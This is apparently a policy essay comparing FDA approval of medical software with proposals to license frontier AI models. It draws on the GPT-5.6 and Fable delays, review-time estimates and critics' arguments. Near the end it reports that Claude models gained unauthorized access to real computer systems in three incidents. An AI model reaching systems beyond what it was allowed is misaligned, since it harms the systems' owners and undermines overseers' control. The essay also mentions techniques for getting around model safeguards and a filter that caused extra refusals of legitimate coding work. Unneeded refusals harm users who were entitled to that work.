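Public access to GPT-5.6 came 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, so some of that wait would probably have happened anyway. Fable's 19 days are a cleaner measure, because customers already had the model and lost it. But that was a recall, which disrupts people in a way that a later launch does not.

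Both delays were short compared with the FDA's median of 142 days for AI-enabled 510(k) devices in 2025. The uncertainty was a bigger problem than the lost time. The Cato Institute argued that no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, similarly told Roytburg and Nolan that the licensing regime was "informal" and lacked consistent rules. Other critics worried that companies had no way to appeal a decision against them. OpenAI warned in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the arrangement kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, and did not want it to become the "long-term default".

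In the government's defense, the framework was not due until August 1, and a model that can find security holes is just as dangerous before the rules are finished. The episode is therefore decent evidence about improvised review, but weak evidence about a licensing law with published criteria.

Delaying the release of a model that is good at finding software flaws by a few weeks could have some value even if reviewers learned nothing about the model, provided defenders used the time to fix those flaws. This is one of the government's reasons for delay, and it has no counterpart in the evidence on medical devices, since a heart implant does not get safer while it waits for approval.

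### Where approval fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, whose work with Grimmer and Lomazoff supplied the theory that review creates demand, has also studied whether FDA-style rules suit frontier AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a rule that makes a firm test its product and lets the regulator use the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. This definition excludes entry permits that require no tests and reporting rules that give the regulator no veto. The paper notes that the tests cost far more than the agency's decision, which matches ASPE's estimate for medical devices.

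In their account, drug approval works because regulators can tell what the product is, which firms make it, whether those firms have tested it and what is likely to go wrong. Each of these is harder to determine for frontier AI.

Other companies can retrain a released AI model on new data or connect it to tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. Regulators would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The FDA can pool reports from everyone who takes the same drug or has the same hip implant, but AI regulators could not always apply findings about one version of a model to another.

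The harms are also hard to predict. Doctors have spent decades studying how drugs damage the liver, so reviewers know what to measure. With frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell argue, people may be able to name a harm without being able to give it a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of yet. They cite bank stress tests as a warning, because regulators ran them before the 2008 financial crisis without imagining a severe enough fall in house prices.

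Ordinary statistics are also less useful for frontier models. The 900 people in the IDx-DR trial were enough to estimate how often the software misses eye disease, because future patients will resemble them. An attacker looks for the one request that works, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is poor evidence of how well a model will withstand attacks.

Finally, a dangerous AI model could affect people in countries that never licensed it, and thieves could copy a model that its developer had decided not to release. A failed drug, by contrast, usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that uniform international rules matter more for AI than for medicine.

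They do not think these problems are permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators could notice it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. They would begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learn from them.

American drug law developed gradually, starting with inspections and product removals in 1906, then adding review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Those who propose the same approach for frontier models acknowledge its flaw, which is that a regulator cannot learn gradually from a disaster that is hard to recover from.

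Events since 2024 have settled some of their doubts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so a regulator can find them. Government testers had early access to both models that Washington held up. Their objection about risk remains. In its account of the Fable episode, Anthropic conceded that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a newly found way around a model's safeguards.

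### Knowledge, capture and the case for a written rule

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, values approval mainly for the information it produces. Its report, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out as a condition of selling them. Frontier developers similarly have little reason to publish what they know. A company also has the most reason to cooperate just before it can sell, and regulators lose much of their leverage afterwards. The report takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

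Grennan and Town's study of stents supports this, since European doctors learned from trials that only the American rule required. But approval produces only the evidence that the rule requires, as the thin clinical evidence behind many AI-enabled devices shows, and the public sees only what the regulator publishes. The classified test in the June order would inform the developer, a few officials, and perhaps some researchers.

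AI Now also thinks that FDA methods fit a finished application better than the general model underneath. Someone can check whether a tool reads scans as claimed, but the maker of a general-purpose model makes no claim that specific, and nobody can list the model's possible harms in advance. For general models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system, and at requirements to document each model. The FDA takes the same position on generative AI.

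The main objections come from the free-market side. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued that the United States has never had a regulator for a general-purpose technology such as software, because judging a transport system takes different knowledge from judging a game. They expected leading companies to shape the rules and raise their rivals' costs. They also warned that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished.

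Cato, a libertarian think tank, also dislikes FDA-style approval, but its writers thought the summer's improvised process was worse, because an established agency has to give technical reasons, accept criticism and allow appeals. They want Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks. Anthropic, which lost 19 days of sales, also wants a law, one that would let the government block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Cato and Anthropic disagree with supporters of licensing about who should carry the burden of proof, but hardly anyone on record defends the summer's arrangement as a permanent system.

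### Review time

The finding that formal review is a small part of a product's path to market does not carry over well to frontier models. The FDA reviewed IDx-DR in 89 days, after the company had spent about eight years on development. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a review of that length could take up much of the time before a model is replaced.

The table shows why this matters. It assumes that both products sell at a steady rate. The device is assumed to sell for many years, with its maker discounting future sales by 25 percent a year. The AI model is assumed to become obsolete six months after it is ready, even if the regulator is still reviewing it.

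| Length of review | Value lost, device | Value lost, AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6 preview) | 1% | 7% |
| 30 days (limit in the June order) | 2% | 16% |
| 142 days (median AI-enabled 510(k), 2025) | 9% | 78% |
| 372 days (median AI-enabled De Novo, 2024) | 22% | 100% |

The last column is a worst case. If every competitor had to wait equally long, the next model would also arrive late, and each model would keep more of its selling time. The loss is largest when a rival does not need permission. A developer can also let the government test while its own staff are still testing, as Anthropic did in the weeks before it launched Fable. A month of review that overlaps with internal testing costs the company almost nothing.

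A review as slow as an ordinary 510(k) would therefore seriously burden frontier AI, even though it has been tolerable for most medical software. R Street's point about weekly updates is strongest here, if the license covers every update. Licensing only major new models would avoid most of the problem.

### Standards that nobody has written down

Stern found that unsettled requirements slowed device approvals more than new technology did, and this finding carries over to frontier models better than any other. Fable and GPT-5.6 fit the pattern. In both cases the developer had cooperated with officials beforehand and still could not predict what officials would require.

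Anthropic has already begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for scoring techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The draft scores a technique on how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily someone could find it. The method in the Amazon report would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. A company that scores its own failures has an interest in low scores, so the government would need to check them or set them itself.

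A standard for frontier AI would become outdated sooner than one for stents. Once the FDA had published its criteria for drug-eluting stents, the next stent was not going to do something entirely new, whereas each frontier model may have abilities that the previous test did not cover. Officials also have a reason to keep some tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass them. They could still publish how long testing takes, who decides, what happens after a failure and how to appeal.

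Utah's acne pilot and the GPT-5.6 preview both widened access in stages, but Utah had set the number of patients for each stage in advance.

### The burden on small firms

Rogers found that lighter rules helped inexperienced device makers most. This should matter less for frontier developers, since a company that can afford to train such a model can also pay for legal help. The House draft would spare small companies through its $500 million revenue threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded start-up could build a powerful model before it had much revenue. The June order avoids this problem by using the model's abilities as the test.

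Licensing would burden small firms as customers of model developers. Thousands of businesses build products on other companies' models, and they lose access when a model is withdrawn. During the GPT-5.6 preview, 20 partners got the newest model while everyone else waited, and small firms are unlikely to be on such a list. In medical software, the burden of review falls on the applicant, and no study of devices has measured the burden on the applicant's customers.

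R Street's concern about incumbents applies most to developers that approach the frontier with less money, including those that release open models. A strict license could protect the five leading labs from these competitors. The evidence from medical software offers some support for this concern, since Europe's deadline extensions gave existing products years of advantage over new ones.

### Licensing the developer

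Altman's and ControlAI's proposals would license the developer as well as or instead of the product, much as the FDA tried to do in its Pre-Cert pilot. Some of the pilot's problems came from the device law, and a new statute could avoid them. But FDA staff also found that a company's good record could not replace checks on each product. This was the pilot's most important result, and it did not depend on the device law. Relying on a developer's record would be even harder with frontier models, because a new one may do things that no earlier model could.

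A developer's record matters more for judging how well it protects its model from theft and whether it reports accidents. These depend on the company's staff and procedures, so an inspector could assess them before any particular model existed. A license could cover them while reviewers tested the models separately.

Frequent releases would help to enforce licensing rules. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies behave well toward the FDA partly because their profits depend on drugs it has not yet approved. A frontier developer would return to the regulator every few months and have even more to lose from a reputation for hiding problems. Anthropic's commitments after the Fable episode are consistent with this. It promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with the testers and computing power for their research, without a legal obligation to do so.

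### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's change control plans would suit small changes to a released model, especially to its safeguards. With such a plan, Anthropic could have installed its new filter as soon as the filter met agreed targets, without waiting for officials to negotiate.

The plan would need more than one target. Anthropic reported that its filter stopped the known technique almost every time, but customers who were only fixing their own code ran into more refusals. A plan that measured only blocked attacks would have encouraged the company to block nearly everything. Afdideh and colleagues' sepsis experiment also showed the danger of relying on one measure.

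A whole new model is a poor candidate for such a plan, because the developer must know beforehand what will change. Medical device makers have trouble predicting this even for a product with one purpose. But the FDA's rule that competitors may compare their products only with the version it reviewed is worth copying. Without it, a series of small updates could take a model far from anything a regulator had tested.

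### Enough reviewers

The number of reviews would be manageable. If each of five labs released a major model every two months, regulators would review 30 models a year, compared with the 331 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorized in 2025. But each frontier review would be much larger, and CAISI has no large review system like the FDA's.

Under one proposed framework, CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block it, and the developer can go ahead if the office misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the test would then matter only as far as CAISI had the staff to finish it. Without a deadline, a staff shortage would instead cause delays, as it did with Europe's notified bodies.

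That history is a reason not to rely on private verifiers from the start. European authorities typically took nearly three years to designate a notified body, and the House draft would require CAISI to license verifiers in much the same way. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent while there are only about five labs. Whichever kind of reviewer Congress chooses, it should have them in place before the duty begins.

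### Going elsewhere

Device makers responded to regulation by moving launches between Europe and the United States, and developers of medical apps dropped their medical claims. Thierer and Chilson expect AI companies to move abroad. This would be difficult for a large American lab, which depends on data centers, staff and customers in the United States, and a law could cover any model sold there. The record on devices suggests that companies mostly change where they launch first, and an AI developer could likewise release a new model to foreign customers before American ones.

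Customers can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can relocate. Patients do something similar when they use an unreviewed chatbot because the reviewed product is late or expensive. Labs already compete with what Axios calls increasingly capable Chinese open-source models. When Anthropic tested the flaws from the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also identify them. If so, taking Fable off the market did little to keep that ability from attackers, although it may have withheld other abilities.

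Staying just below a threshold is also a rough counterpart to making a wellness claim. Developers know their revenue, so a company near $500 million could arrange its business to stay under that amount. A secret capability threshold is harder to stay just below, but honest companies can't tell whether the rule applies to them without asking. The June order at least gives them a way to ask.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

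Some differences between medical devices and frontier models are too large to correct for by adjusting the medical evidence. A faulty device mainly harms the patient who uses it, and doctors and insurers choose products partly on safety, so approval can raise a device's sales. If someone uses a frontier model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims are not the developer's customers. Buyers will pay less for protection that mostly benefits strangers, so the demand that Carpenter and colleagues describe would be weaker for AI. This also strengthens the case for a legal requirement, because the market gives developers too little incentive to pay for safety themselves.

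The device studies also don't show how large the benefit of licensing would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's delay to every frontier model cost the economy $10 billion a year, and that a major AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. Review would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by at least one percentage point. Rogers could compare patents with injuries because both happened often enough to count. No data set yet contains enough AI disasters to estimate how much review would lower the chance of one, and people who disagree about licensing mostly disagree about that number. Carpenter and Ezell caution that being able to imagine a terrible outcome does not by itself justify the strictest rule.

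Having so few developers makes the policy hard to evaluate afterwards, too. With about five labs under one rule, there is no comparison group like the one Rogers used, and a single refusal would stop a fifth of the industry. Officials also have more room for favoritism when there are so few developers, which is why Cato worries about retaliation against companies the government dislikes.

### Dangers before release

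Medical software can hurt patients only after someone uses it on them, so review before sale comes early enough. A frontier model may be dangerous before release, because someone could steal it or it could cause damage during a test. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, which a model can do before release. A license that applies only at release would miss such events, and could make them more likely if a company kept a powerful model for its own use to avoid the review.

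The nearest medical parallel to a license to train a model above a certain size is the permission drug companies need before testing a drug on people, long before any sale. The Sanders bill would go further by stopping development until a regulator was ready. The evidence on medical software doesn't measure the burden of such a rule. A company that needed permission before training would face delay and uncertainty at its most speculative stage, when investors can most easily withdraw. Device studies are least informative about ideas abandoned at that stage, because those ideas leave no record.
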